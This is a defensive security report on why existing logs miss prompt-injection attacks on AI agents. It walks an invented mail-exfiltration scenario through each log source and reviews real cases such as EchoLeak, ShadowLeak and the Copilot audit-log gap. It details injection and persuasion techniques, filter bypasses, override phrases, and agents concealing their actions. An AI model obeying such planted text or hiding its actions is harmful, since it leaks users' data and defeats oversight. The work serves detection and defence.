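# Detecting attacks on AI agents: what security logs miss and what agents need to record

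## How security monitoring works and how an AI agent works

Organisations look for intrusions mainly by searching logs. Computers, network devices and applications write an entry when someone signs in, starts a program, opens a connection or changes a setting, and security staff search those entries for signs of an attacker. AI agents now produce such entries too. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop: the model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Agents read mail, search files and write code for the people who deploy them. They also read text written by strangers, and an attacker can plant text that steers an agent into harmful actions, which it performs with its owner's accounts and approved tools. This section explains how monitoring finds ordinary attacks and what happens inside an agent between a request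 and an action, since both help explain why attacks on agents are hard to detect.

### What a SIEM collects and how its rules work

Security monitoring usually centres on a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide from the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), describes how a SIEM collects logs from many sources in one place, then applies detection rules, filters and a baseline of normal activity to pick out what is unusual.

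The same agency's companion guide, *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, lists the logs to send to a SIEM, roughly in order of importance. Records from individual computers come first, covering programs run, commands typed, files downloaded and connections opened. Network device logs are next, covering firewall decisions, web requests and remote-access sessions. Sign-ins and account changes rank lower, followed by cloud services' audit logs and database queries. For mail appliances, the agency asks for the sender, recipients, subject, attachment names and the reputation of the sending domain. It does not ask for the body of the message, which is reasonable when the threat is a malicious attachment or a known bad sender.

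The agency also warns against collecting everything, because large volumes of logs cost money and produce false alarms that tire analysts until they miss real ones. Gaps in collection are just as harmful. If a company has twelve directory servers but forwards logs from only ten, the SIEM cannot detect what happens on the other two.

A correlation rule joins log entries that share a field, such as an account, machine or network address, and fall within a set time window. This requires the sources to use the same field names and synchronized clocks, which they seldom do at first. For example, one product writes "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress".

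The software company Elastic ships its SIEM with a simple rule called *Multiple Logon Failure Followed by Logon Success*. It looks for five failed network sign-ins and then a successful one, all on the same computer and from the same address, within five seconds. The SIEM runs the rule every five minutes over the last nine minutes of logs. A match suggests that someone guessed passwords until one worked. The failures can involve different accounts, so the rule also covers an attacker who tries one common password against many users. Elastic warns that expired service passwords and misconfigured logins can also trigger it.

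Roth (2023), in *Correlation*, joined the same two kinds of event by user account over ten minutes instead. His version can catch slow password guessing against one account from several addresses, which Elastic's would miss, but it also flags people who have forgotten their passwords. What a rule can find depends on the joining field and the time window. Panther, another security vendor, suggests adding the address and browser type to the account name, which helps distinguish a hijacked account from its rightful user. All of these rules can detect an attack only if it shows up in a field that some system logs.

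### What EDR and behaviour analytics add

EDR, or endpoint detection and response, is software that watches processes, files and connections on a computer. In a memorandum to US federal agencies, the White House (2021) described it as continuous monitoring of devices such as workstations, phones and servers, combined with automated, rule-based response. An EDR product might detect that a word processor has launched a command shell and stop the shell before it does damage.

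Behaviour analytics compares a user's, machine's or agent's activity with its own past activity, so nobody has to foresee the pattern, as the author of a fixed rule must. Elastic's rule above uses a fixed count of five, whereas Elastic's *Spike in Failed Logon Events* uses machine learning to look for an unusual jump in failures. It can also raise false alarms, for example when a mail program keeps trying an old password after its owner has changed it. In *User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA) For Enterprise Security*, Splunk makes the commercial argument that older tools aim to block known outside attackers and let authorised users go about their business, so they miss a trusted user who misuses valid access.

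The baseline is the weak point. ASD's ACSC expects a security team to spend at least several weeks building one, and warns that the activity of an intruder already present during those weeks may be included as normal. The agency recommends both rules and baselines against attackers who "live off the land", using a system's own legitimate administrative tools instead of bringing malware, but still calls the technique difficult to detect. This technique is probably the older threat most similar to an attack on an agent.

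### The agent loop

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an autonomous, goal-oriented system with a language model as its central reasoning engine. The model only turns text into more text. The harness, which is the code around the model, builds its prompt, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. For example, when a user asks an assistant to find a free hour next week for a meeting, the loop runs as follows.

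1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given for one model call. It typically includes the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and any earlier conversation or stored notes. Each identifiable piece is a segment.
2. The harness sends the context to the model, and the model returns text.
3. That text is either an answer for the user or a tool call, a structured request that the harness run a function. Here it asks for next week's calendar entries.
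4. The harness runs the function, using whatever account or access key it holds, and receives the entries.
5. The harness adds the entries to the context as a new segment and calls the model again.

The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. A single request may run the loop once or dozens of times. Zhang and colleagues divide the same process into eight stages and call the harness the "client". Their client finds its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside data and services.

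The model never accesses the calendar directly, so the calendar's own log can show the time, the operation and the account used, which belongs to the harness or to the user it acts for. Some segment of the context led the model to request the operation, but unless someone stores the context, there is no record of which segment it was.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A program can send a database a command separately from the values it applies to, so that a value cannot run as a command. Language models in ordinary use have no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page reach the model as one sequence. The harness can label each segment, and developers train models to give some labels more weight than others, but the labels are part of the same sequence and nothing outside the model enforces them. An attacker can also imitate them.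 Zhang and colleagues describe retrieved documents that contain a fake end-of-document marker, followed by the attacker's text posing as a new instruction.

Prompt injection means getting hostile instructions into that sequence. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types them to the agent, as when a customer tells a bank's assistant to drop its privacy rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in content that the agent will read while doing someone else's task, such as a web page, a shared document, an email, or the output of a tool. After a direct attack, the account that sent the hostile text is often the one to investigate, but after an indirect attack, the account in the log belongs to the victim, who may only have asked for a summary.

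The position of text in the context can also help an attacker. According to Zhang and colleagues, models are more likely to follow text near the end of a long prompt, which is where a harness often appends tool results. They consider this a contributing factor and identify the missing boundary between instructions and data as the root cause.

### Why these attacks count as persuasion

Many attacks on computers need a software flaw or a stolen password. A persuasion-based attack needs neither, because the attacker convinces the model through text. Here, "convincing" means changing the model's next output by giving it the kind of reasons that would persuade a person. It doesn't imply that the model has anything like beliefs.

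*The Long Con on the Web* (2026), a study of fraud against coding agents, sorts the reasons a planted page gives an agent for an unwanted act into four strategies. The page may present the act as a formal step under an invented policy, with reference numbers. It may offer the act as a shortcut past a slow procedure, warn that the task will fail without it, or set a deadline that the agent cannot check. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection techniques, adds familiar sales tactics, including offering a false choice, asking the agent to return a favour, accusing it of inconsistency and offering to take all responsibility. Cruder prompt injections, such as a flat order to ignore earlier instructions, rely much less on argument.

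Once the model produces the tool call, the harness runs it like any other. The account is valid, the tool is approved, and the agent is within its permissions. *When AI agents go rogue* (Earnest, 2026), a marketing post for the security vendor OpenText, compares such an agent to an insider whose activity looks normal in the logs.

### Does the wording matter?

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested how the wording of a phishing email changes what an email agent does with it. Each agent acted as an inbox assistant that received one email at a time and returned an action, with a draft reply if needed. The study counted a phishing email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. It counted the agent as complying if it clicked a link, supplied information or drafted an unsafe reply.

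One model wrote the emails from a page of instructions, which a second model revised over several rounds. The researchers kept a revision only when the agent under test did worse against the resulting emails. The second model also judged whether the emails were realistic. The researchers ruled out fake system messages and explicit orders to override instructions, which left social engineering, so the study comes closer than most to testing persuasion on its own.

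Tan and colleagues first tested six agents on phishing emails from public collections. The agents detected every email and complied with none. The researchers then tested emails tuned against each agent. They measured susceptibility with a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed detections, compliance and classification errors. Qwen3.7-Plus's score rose from 0.12 with untuned synthetic emails to 0.95 with tuned ones, while the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash barely changed. Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 missed many of the tuned emails but complied with fewer. The researchers then distilled a general set of writing instructions and tested it on nine other agents. Four of these detected fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%.

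The most effective emails tended to read like the next message in ongoing work, such as a request from a colleague on a shared project who needs one more item to finish. The researchers call this framing commitment and consistency. To see how much it contributed, they removed it from the general instructions and then replaced it with open appeals to authority and urgency.

| Framing of the emails | Gemini 3.5 Flash: detected / complied | GPT-5.4: detected / complied |
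|---|---|---|
| Original, with commitment framing | 67% / 8% | 25% / 17% |
| Commitment framing removed | 92% / 8% | 58% / 0% |
| Authority and urgency instead | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The rise in detection from 25% to 100% on GPT-5.4 is good evidence that framing matters, but the samples were probably small. Every rate in the comparison is a multiple of one twelfth, which suggests about a dozen phishing emails per cell, so GPT-5.4's fall in compliance from 17% to zero would amount to two emails. Each variant also used a new batch of emails, which may have differed in other ways. The agents only chose actions, and nobody carried them out.

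Evidence from web agents supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted persuasive text in copies of six popular websites and tested each of six models on 630 combinations of task and attack. The agents clicked the planted button or link in about 25% of the 3,780 runs, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Each attack combined a principle of persuasion with a manipulation technique, sometimes a blunt override command, so the 25% does not measure the effect of persuasion alone.

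The most effective appeal also seems to vary by model. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) covers a related problem, users who try to talk a model into harmful answers. It found that scarcity was the strongest appeal overall, while authority ranked first for some models and last for Llama 3. In the study by Tan and colleagues, by contrast, scarcity and urgency made emails easier for agents to catch. A filter that searches incoming text for threats and deadlines would have stopped the emails that those agents already handled safely and let through the ones that read like ordinary project correspondence.

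## One attack followed through the logs a company already keeps

The following attack is invented, but researchers have tested agents against most of its parts. This section assumes that the agent complies and describes what the company's existing logs would show afterwards.

### The mail example

A purchasing manager uses an AI assistant that can search her mail, open shared documents, read chat and send messages from her account. An outside vendor hosts the assistant. An attacker has taken over the mailbox of one of her company's suppliers.

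1. On Tuesday the attacker emails the manager from the supplier's mailbox. The message quotes a made-up finance policy, under which anyone preparing a supplier report must send the current bank-details sheet to an outside address for "verification".
2. On Friday the manager asks the assistant to summarise the week's supplier emails.
3. The assistant searches her mailbox and reads 14 messages, including the attacker's.
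4. It finds the bank-details sheet in the shared documents and opens it.
5. It emails the sheet from the manager's account to the outside address.
6. It gives her an accurate summary that leaves out the message it sent.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 100 test tasks of this kind, in which the user is honest and the attacker controls only a document. In one, an email claims to authorise the agent to draft a reply for the team and quotes a standard operating procedure. In another, a handoff note leads the agent to send an email that should have stayed a draft. Some of the planted documents also instruct the agent not to mention what it changed. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an emailed attack that could extract data through a deployed product, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

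The sender strongly affects whether an agent follows a hostile email. *ClawSafety* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, hid hostile emails among 14 to 20 legitimate ones. The agents always rejected emails from unknown addresses, and they gave up data most readily when the request came from a team lead or direct manager. They also checked requests against other files, and flagged a change from the team's treasurer because five other sources contradicted it. The attacker in the mail example therefore uses a real supplier's mailbox and asks for a file, which leaves the agent fewer facts to check. A careful agent might still refuse, since a supplier has no authority over the company's finance policy.

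### What each log source records

The sources below include data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which checks files and messages for sensitive content before they leave the company. They also include a model gateway, a server that passes requests from the company's applications to model providers, usually to control access and cost.

| Log source | What it records | Rule that could fire | Why it probably would not |
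|---|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway, incoming | Sender, recipient, subject, sender checks, malware verdict | Forged sender, bad link, malicious attachment | The mailbox is real, and the email has no link or attachment |
| Sign-in and token log | The assistant obtains an access token for the manager | Repeated failures, new country, missing second factor | The token is valid and rests on her earlier sign-in |
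| Document-store audit log | Her account opens one sheet | Bulk download, access from an unusual place | It is one file, and she may open it |
| Web proxy | Her browser connects to the assistant's website | Blocked destination, large upload | The site is approved, and the sheet never passes through her browser |
| EDR | Her browser runs as usual | Unusual program or command | The assistant starts nothing on her computer |
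| Mail gateway, outgoing | Sender, recipient, subject, size | New outside recipient | Staff write to new addresses every day, so few companies alert on it |
| DLP | A match with a rule, if there is one | Bank account numbers or a confidential label going outside | The sheet has no label, or the rule only warns |
| Model gateway | Time, account, model, amount of text, sometimes the text itself | Known injection phrase | The email reads like policy, and the vendor may call the model without using the company's gateway |

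Microsoft's products show how much of this detail real logs contain. In *Advanced Hunting*, Pandey (2021) announced that Microsoft's mail log would include the results of the standard sender checks, which test whether a message comes from the domain it claims. The attacker's email passes because it comes from the supplier's domain. For attachments, Microsoft lists the file size and a verdict on malware or phishing. The filter that produces the verdict may well examine the wording, but if it finds nothing wrong, these fields give an analyst no reason to look again.

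Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* examines real logs of an action much like the sending step, in which an agent emailed an outside address on his behalf from a test account. The mail record contained the agent's identifier, his user name, the recipient, the subject and the size. The network address in it belonged to Microsoft, and Graeber found the true one only in a second log, which covers requests to Microsoft's programming interface. A third log, for sign-ins, showed the agent's permissions and that an existing token had satisfied the second-factor check. Shared token and request identifiers let him join the three records exactly.

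Together they fully record who sent what, when and how, but no field contains the text that prompted the message. The software field in all three lists PowerShell, a command-line tool, so Graeber probably issued the request himself without a language model. An agent following the instructions in the attacker's email would leave much the same records.

Not every log allows such clean joins. In a companion post, an agent added a new password to another application, but the audit entry for that change had no network address and labeled the agent "notAgentic". Graeber could connect that entry to the others only by time and agent identifier, a method he warns is prone to error. He attributed the unfilled fields to the product still being in preview in May 2026.

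Sign-in rules may also miss the agent. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that agent sign-ins now appear in existing logs under new values that older rules and alerts do not recognise. They can appear in any of Microsoft's four types of sign-in log. An agent's sign-in is also unlikely to stand out, because ordinary programs sign in on users' behalf so often that Microsoft groups the entries to make them readable. An agent with no identity of its own is even harder to detect. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) observes that systems often log an agent's request in the same way as an action by the user.

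The document store records that the manager's account opened the sheet. Apps4.Pro's *How to Audit SharePoint*, a vendor's guide to Microsoft's document store, suggests watching for a user who downloads more than 200 files in 24 hours or connects from a new country. The assistant opens one file, far below that download threshold. The record is also weak evidence that someone opened the sheet deliberately. In *What level of M365/EntraID/Azure auditing is needed to unequivocally determine user activity*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, an investigator describes finding many file-access events for a user who had never opened the files, because the browser had loaded them in advance.

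Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, leaves a more useful record. For each exchange, Microsoft logs the user, the files and emails Copilot accessed, any sensitivity labels on them, and whether a detector found a prompt injection in each one. If the manager's assistant were Copilot, one entry could list both the attacker's email and the bank-details sheet. The entry contains only ID numbers for the prompt and response, and analysts view the text in a separate tool. An analyst who opened the entry could read all 14 emails and probably spot the odd one, but would need a reason to open it.

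### Causes of the gap

The manager allowed her assistant to do each step in the mail example. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can usually fix a conventional one, but David C argues that nobody can fully fix a language model, because it does not separate instructions from data.

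The order of events is more informative than any single event. In *Why context rules in the AI era*, an opinion column in SC Media, the head of a security vendor argues that reading sensitive data and then sending an external message is a different risk from doing either alone. A SIEM rule could look for that sequence, but it would also match whenever the manager asked the assistant to send the sheet to the company's auditor. Grouping events by token identifier may not separate Friday's summary from her other tasks, because one token may cover everything the assistant does for her until it expires.

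No log entry shows which text led to the next action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. The assistant's email to the attacker is such a call, since the manager authorised only a summary. Calls are harder to trace when several agents share the work. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent passes a task to a second, which calls an outside service, and the log shows the second agent's call but not who started the task.

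Storing the full conversation would help, but it would not by itself show which inputs led to the agent's action. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) treats finding those inputs as an open research problem. Previous methods ranked the inputs to find one main cause, whereas this paper's method looks for the inputs that answer a specific question, such as where a parameter came from or which policy justified the action. In the mail example, naming one main cause would hide the fact that the manager's request explains why the assistant was reading mail, while the attacker's email supplied both the outside address and the apparent permission to use it.

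An assistant's work also varies from run to run. The same request on another Friday might lead it to read 5 emails or 40, open several documents or none, and perhaps send a reply. A piece published by CyberScoop argues that behaviour analytics would flag a compromised agent as soon as it acted outside its normal pattern, and that network monitoring could identify the stolen data. This is plausible for a narrow agent, such as one that reads invoices and writes to a single accounting system. But a general assistant normally reads mail, opens sheets and sends messages, so a model trained on the manager's habits could flag little except the recipient.

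The evidence that would distinguish the attack from ordinary work is in free text, which the rules do not parse. David C advises against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. Zhang and colleagues propose monitoring tool results for a shift from data to instructions, such as when an email search returns a message telling the agent to delete a folder. They consider such language a strong sign of attack because they assume that tools return structured data. But emails are free text and often contain ordinary instructions, such as a supplier's "please send the signed form by Friday", so such a detector would probably flag much of the manager's inbox.

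Finally, the run takes place on the vendor's servers, so the company's web proxy and EDR cover only the manager's browser. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how the affected party sees only what the agent did from outside, while the vendor holds detailed logs but has no quick way to find the right session, as happened in the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Running the agent in-house restores only some visibility. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) considers a hijacked agent on a computing cluster that sends data out inside encrypted requests to a model provider. DLP and intrusion detection struggle to interpret these requests.

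### Signals that could still fire

DLP has the best chance, because it can act before the sheet leaves. One of Microsoft's example policies blocks mail labelled "highly confidential" unless it is going to an approved domain. In the mail example, this would stop the attack whatever the assistant had read, if someone had labelled the sheet. A rule can also look for content such as bank account numbers. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Purview DLP Blocks Sharing Files with Specific Domains or Users* (2026), Microsoft's rule against sharing files with named outsiders must include a label, a sensitive data type or a trained classifier, so a list of bad domains is not enough on its own.

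Some DLP protection depends on a person being present. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Outlook DLP Policy Tips Highlight Email with Sensitivity Labels* (2023) describes a check that runs while someone writes a message and forces them to deal with the warning before sending. That warning doesn't appear when an assistant sends mail through an API, so a company needs a rule that also blocks the message on the server. A sensitivity label may help even if the message gets through, because the access rights attached to it can stop an outsider from opening the file.

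The new recipient is an anomaly, but a weak one by itself. If 1,000 employees each write to two new outside addresses a week, a rule that flags new recipients would raise 2,000 alerts a week, and the attack would be one of them. Limiting the rule to agent-sent messages whose attachments contain bank details would cut the number sharply, but it requires logs that distinguish the assistant from the manager. David C points out that attackers probably have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls may also expose an attack at an early stage. That would not help against an email that worked the first time.

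An analyst would learn from any of these alerts that the manager's account had sent a sheet to a strange address. The likely explanations would be a stolen account, a dishonest employee or a mistake. The manager would say that she only asked for a summary, and nothing in the conventional logs could confirm it.

### How to repeat the test

A company can run the same exercise on its own agents in a test account, with made-up bank details and an outside address it controls.

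1. List the agent's tools, the accounts it uses, the place where it runs and the owner of each log. Include logs that only the vendor holds.
2. Plant a harmless version of the attacker's email and give the agent an ordinary task. Repeat this several times, because the agent's behaviour varies. If it refuses every time, make the tool calls by hand from the agent's account, since the aim is to test the logs.
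3. Export every entry from that period and note how long each log took to arrive, especially the vendor's.
4. For each entry, write down who acted, what they did, when, in which system, from where and by what means. Graeber uses these six questions, with the name of the field that answers each one. Leave a blank where no field does.
5. Join the entries. Mark each join as exact if the records share an identifier, or as a guess if only the time and account match.
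6. Run the existing detection rules over the attack and over a few dozen ordinary tasks. A rule that fires on both does not help much.
7. Give the entries to an analyst who does not know what happened, without the agent's conversation, and ask the five questions below.

| Question | Answer in the mail example | What conventional logs usually provide |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | 14 emails and the bank-details sheet | The sheet's name and perhaps identifiers for the emails |
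| Whose instruction did it follow? | The manager's for the summary, the attacker's for sending the sheet | Nothing |
| Which tools ran, with what arguments? | Mail search, document search, file open and mail send, with the search terms, file name and recipient | The file access and the sent message, but seldom the searches |
| Under whose authority? | The manager's, through the access she gave the assistant | Her account and sometimes the agent's identity, but not the task she set |
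| What left the organisation? | The sheet, to the outside address, and everything the assistant read, to its vendor | The recipient, subject and size of the message |

Records of authority alone would not reveal the attack. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, requires records of who requested an action, which agents planned and executed it, which tool they used, whose authority they acted under and which constraints applied. In the mail example, the manager made the request, her assistant planned and carried out the work, and the mail tool ran with her permission. These records are accurate and look proper because none of them covers the email that the assistant read.

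## What the logs showed in real incidents

The mail example is invented, but researchers and attackers have done similar things to real products since 2025. Some of the cases below are demonstrations, in which researchers built an attack to test a product and reported it to the vendor. The others are attacks on real systems, not all of which succeeded. A demonstration can show which records would exist, but not how long a victim would take to notice, because the researchers already know about the attack. For demonstrations, the table gives the time until the vendor fixed the flaw instead.

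| Case | Kind | Who noticed, and from what | How long it took | What would have shown it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Demonstration | The researchers who built it, in January 2025 | About four months to a fix | Which email led to the link in Copilot's answer |
| ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT | Demonstration | The researchers who built it, by June 2025 | About seven weeks to a fix | The web addresses the agent opened |
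| Copilot audit gap | Logging fault | A developer testing the audit log, in July 2025 | 11 months after another researcher had shown it in public | The name of each file Copilot read |
| Planted text on public web pages | Attempted attacks | Security teams scanning the web | Unknown | Which agents read the pages, and what they did next |
| Cline, a coding assistant | Attack | The public, after a tampered release in February 2026 | 20 days after the attacker planted the text | The text the agent read, next to the commands it ran |
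| Hugging Face | Intrusion by a laboratory's agents, without persuasion | The victim, by 16 July 2026 | Five days or less for the victim, nine for the operator | An identifier linking the activity to one agent run |

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, a research group at the security company Aim Security, built EchoLeak, an attack that needed one email to an employee whose company used Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched her mailbox and files and could pick up the attacker's email along with internal documents. The email contained instructions for Copilot to put the most sensitive information it had in a web address. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Ravia's team then got the data out.

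1. Microsoft filtered incoming text for injected prompts. The researchers wrote the email as instructions to its human reader and never mentioned AI, so the filter let it through.
2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common format that puts the address on a separate line.
3. The researchers had Copilot present the link as an image, because browsers load images without a click.
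4. Copilot's web page loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any other address on request, including the attacker's.

The employee would have noticed a broken image at most. Copilot normally names its sources, which might have led her to the email, but the attacker had included an instruction never to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed it.

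Some evidence would still have crossed the company's own network. Her browser sent a request to Microsoft Teams whose address contained both the attacker's server and the stolen text. A web proxy that recorded full addresses would have kept both, but its rules would probably not have flagged a short request to a Microsoft service that the company used every day. After Aim Labs published the method, a company could have searched its old proxy logs for such requests, which an analyst would have had little reason to do before.

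The email might have stood out to anyone who read it. To make Copilot retrieve it for many different questions, the researchers wrote a very long message that repeated the same instructions under different headings, such as a guide to leave of absence and a list of common HR questions. A filter that examined the body could search for that repetition, but the mail logs described in the previous section leave the body out.

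The *EchoLeak* case study links the instruction not to mention the email to failures of audit logging. It recommends that companies log prompts, sources and outgoing requests. It also rates several defences against each step of the attack, and lists monitoring of outgoing traffic as unable to stop the final leak. These ratings are theoretical, since the researchers worked from public reports and ran no experiments.

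Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published it on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Customers would have found this hard to check, because Copilot's answers would not have named the email and the proxy entries would have looked like ordinary Teams traffic.

### ShadowLeak

The ShadowLeak attack left even less evidence for the customer to find. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends several minutes reading sources before writing a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware showed that one email could make the agent send personal data from the inbox to a server they controlled.

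Radware's technical account, *ShadowLeak*, includes the failed attempts. The agent refused a plain request to send the data. When the researchers disguised the request, it treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. They then told the agent which browsing tool to use and asked it to retry if the connection failed. Finally, they told it to convert the data to Base64 "for security". Base64 rewrites text as letters, digits and a few symbols, which anyone can turn back into the original, so it gave no protection. But it meant that the browsing tool received no readable personal data. Radware reports that this version worked every time but doesn't give the number of runs.

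The email's wording resembles that of the attacks on coding agents described in the first section. The email claimed that the agent had full authorisation, called the attacker's server a compliance system, warned that the report would be deficient if the agent did not comply, and set an end-of-day deadline. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), an advisory for companies, reports that a simpler version succeeded about half the time and that adding urgency and an official-looking address raised the success rate considerably.

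The agent and the browsing tool that contacted the attacker both ran in OpenAI's cloud. The request never passed through the customer's computers or network, so the web gateway, endpoint software and browser controls could not inspect it. Radware concludes that the victim has no forensic evidence at its own boundary. That is probably right about the leak itself. The hostile email would still be in the inbox, and the mail provider might have recorded the agent's access to it, but neither would show that any data had left.

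OpenAI was in a better position to detect the attack because its systems ran the tool calls, and so handled the address, the encoded string and any failed attempts. It is unusual for an agent to read an email and then try several times to open an unfamiliar address from it, adding a long encoded string each time. A customer could have looked for the same pattern if OpenAI had supplied the addresses the agent opened and the sources it had read.

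Radware advises companies to log who did what, and why, for every agent action. Conventional logs lack the "why", and a company that uses a hosted agent depends on the vendor for it. Radware also suggests removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this much less effective than checking whether the agent's actions still match the user's request. Radware sells security products for agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its reasoning also holds for the mail example, where the attacker's text is in plain view and removing hidden text would not help.

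Radware reported the flaw through a bug-reporting service on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September. The published accounts describe a demonstration and report no known victims.

### The Copilot audit gap

Both of those attacks avoided the records a company would normally check, whereas the Copilot audit gap was a fault in such a record. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was testing software that relied on Microsoft's audit log. He noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and used its contents without the access appearing in the log.

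Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that the audit log named a file when a user asked Copilot to summarise it, but omitted the file if the user also asked Copilot not to link to it. An employee planning to take documents to a competitor could have used this to read them unnoticed. A user who just disliked links in summaries would have caused the same gap by accident.

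Korman reported the problem immediately. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Microsoft told him it would not notify customers or assign the flaw a public vulnerability number, because it rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman objected that companies subject to health-privacy law rely on these logs to show who has opened sensitive files.

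Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had already told Microsoft about the fault. He demonstrated it publicly at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*, so customers' logs may have been incomplete for at least a year before the full fix. Nobody outside Microsoft can easily estimate how many entries lack a file name.

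For detection, this fault is in some ways worse than having no log. An analyst who finds no log for an agent knows that something is missing, but one who searches a working log for a confidential file and finds no access will probably conclude that nobody opened it. A SIEM rule that counts file reads would also miss the access, without raising an error. Alerting on every Copilot entry that lists no file would not help much, since many ordinary questions involve no file.

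Korman tested requests typed by a user. An attacker might have been able to make the same request by email, since EchoLeak had already made Copilot leave a source out of its answer. If the manager's assistant in the mail example had been Copilot in early 2025, the attacker could have tried to keep the bank-details sheet out of the log by adding one sentence about links to the email.

After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* repeated the test by asking Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record now named the files Copilot had read. This confirms that the fix works for that wording, but other wordings may still produce incomplete records. A company that depends on such a log can ask its agent for the same test file in a dozen ways and check that every request produces a complete entry.

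### Planted text on public web pages

Several security teams now search the public web for text aimed at AI agents. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 examples from live websites. The sites contained planted instructions for agents to buy running shoes, send $5,000 through a payment site, delete a database or rate a job applicant as extremely qualified. One page, a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, contained 24 injection attempts intended to make an automated reviewer approve it.

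Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had worked on a deployed ad-review agent. It graded the severity of each example by what the author intended, because it had little evidence about which techniques succeeded. It also classified 85.2% of the injections it found as social engineering, a category much broader than what this report calls persuasion. The category includes a hidden line on a personal blog that orders an AI system to ignore its instructions and print "cabbage" five million times.

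Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a larger search of an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Google first searched for known phrases, such as "if you are an AI", then had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from articles about prompt injection. The genuine attempts included pranks, advertising and efforts to keep AI systems away, and a small number aimed to steal data or delete files. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google described them as unsophisticated and did not find significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

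That search would miss the most worrying attacks. The archive excludes most social media and any page behind a login, and no public archive contains private email. Searching for known phrases is also more likely to find crude injections than ones that read like ordinary correspondence. The security company Forcepoint, whose findings appear in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, also relied on patterns such as "ignore previous instructions". The low sophistication that Google found is partly a result of where and how it searched.

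Later reports suggest that criminal interest is growing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes sites where the security company Zscaler found hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

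All of these discoveries came from copies of web pages, not from victims' logs. They show that someone planted hostile text, but not that an agent read it or acted on it, so there is no detection delay to measure. Unit 42 published the addresses of the pages it found, so a company whose agents browse through its own network can search its proxy logs for them. A match would show that something visited the page. To learn whether the visitor was an agent and whether the text changed its behaviour, an investigator would need the agent's own record of what it read and did next.

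### The attack on Cline

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant, did real damage. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to sort bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, where they are called issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening an issue. The agent could also run commands, and The Hacker News (2026) attributes the flaw partly to a configuration mistake that gave the agent excessive permissions.

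Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed that instructions hidden in an issue's title could make the agent run commands. From there, an attacker could reach the automated jobs that published Cline and steal their access keys. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and got no answer to two follow-up messages. According to a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he demonstrated the attack on a copy of the project.

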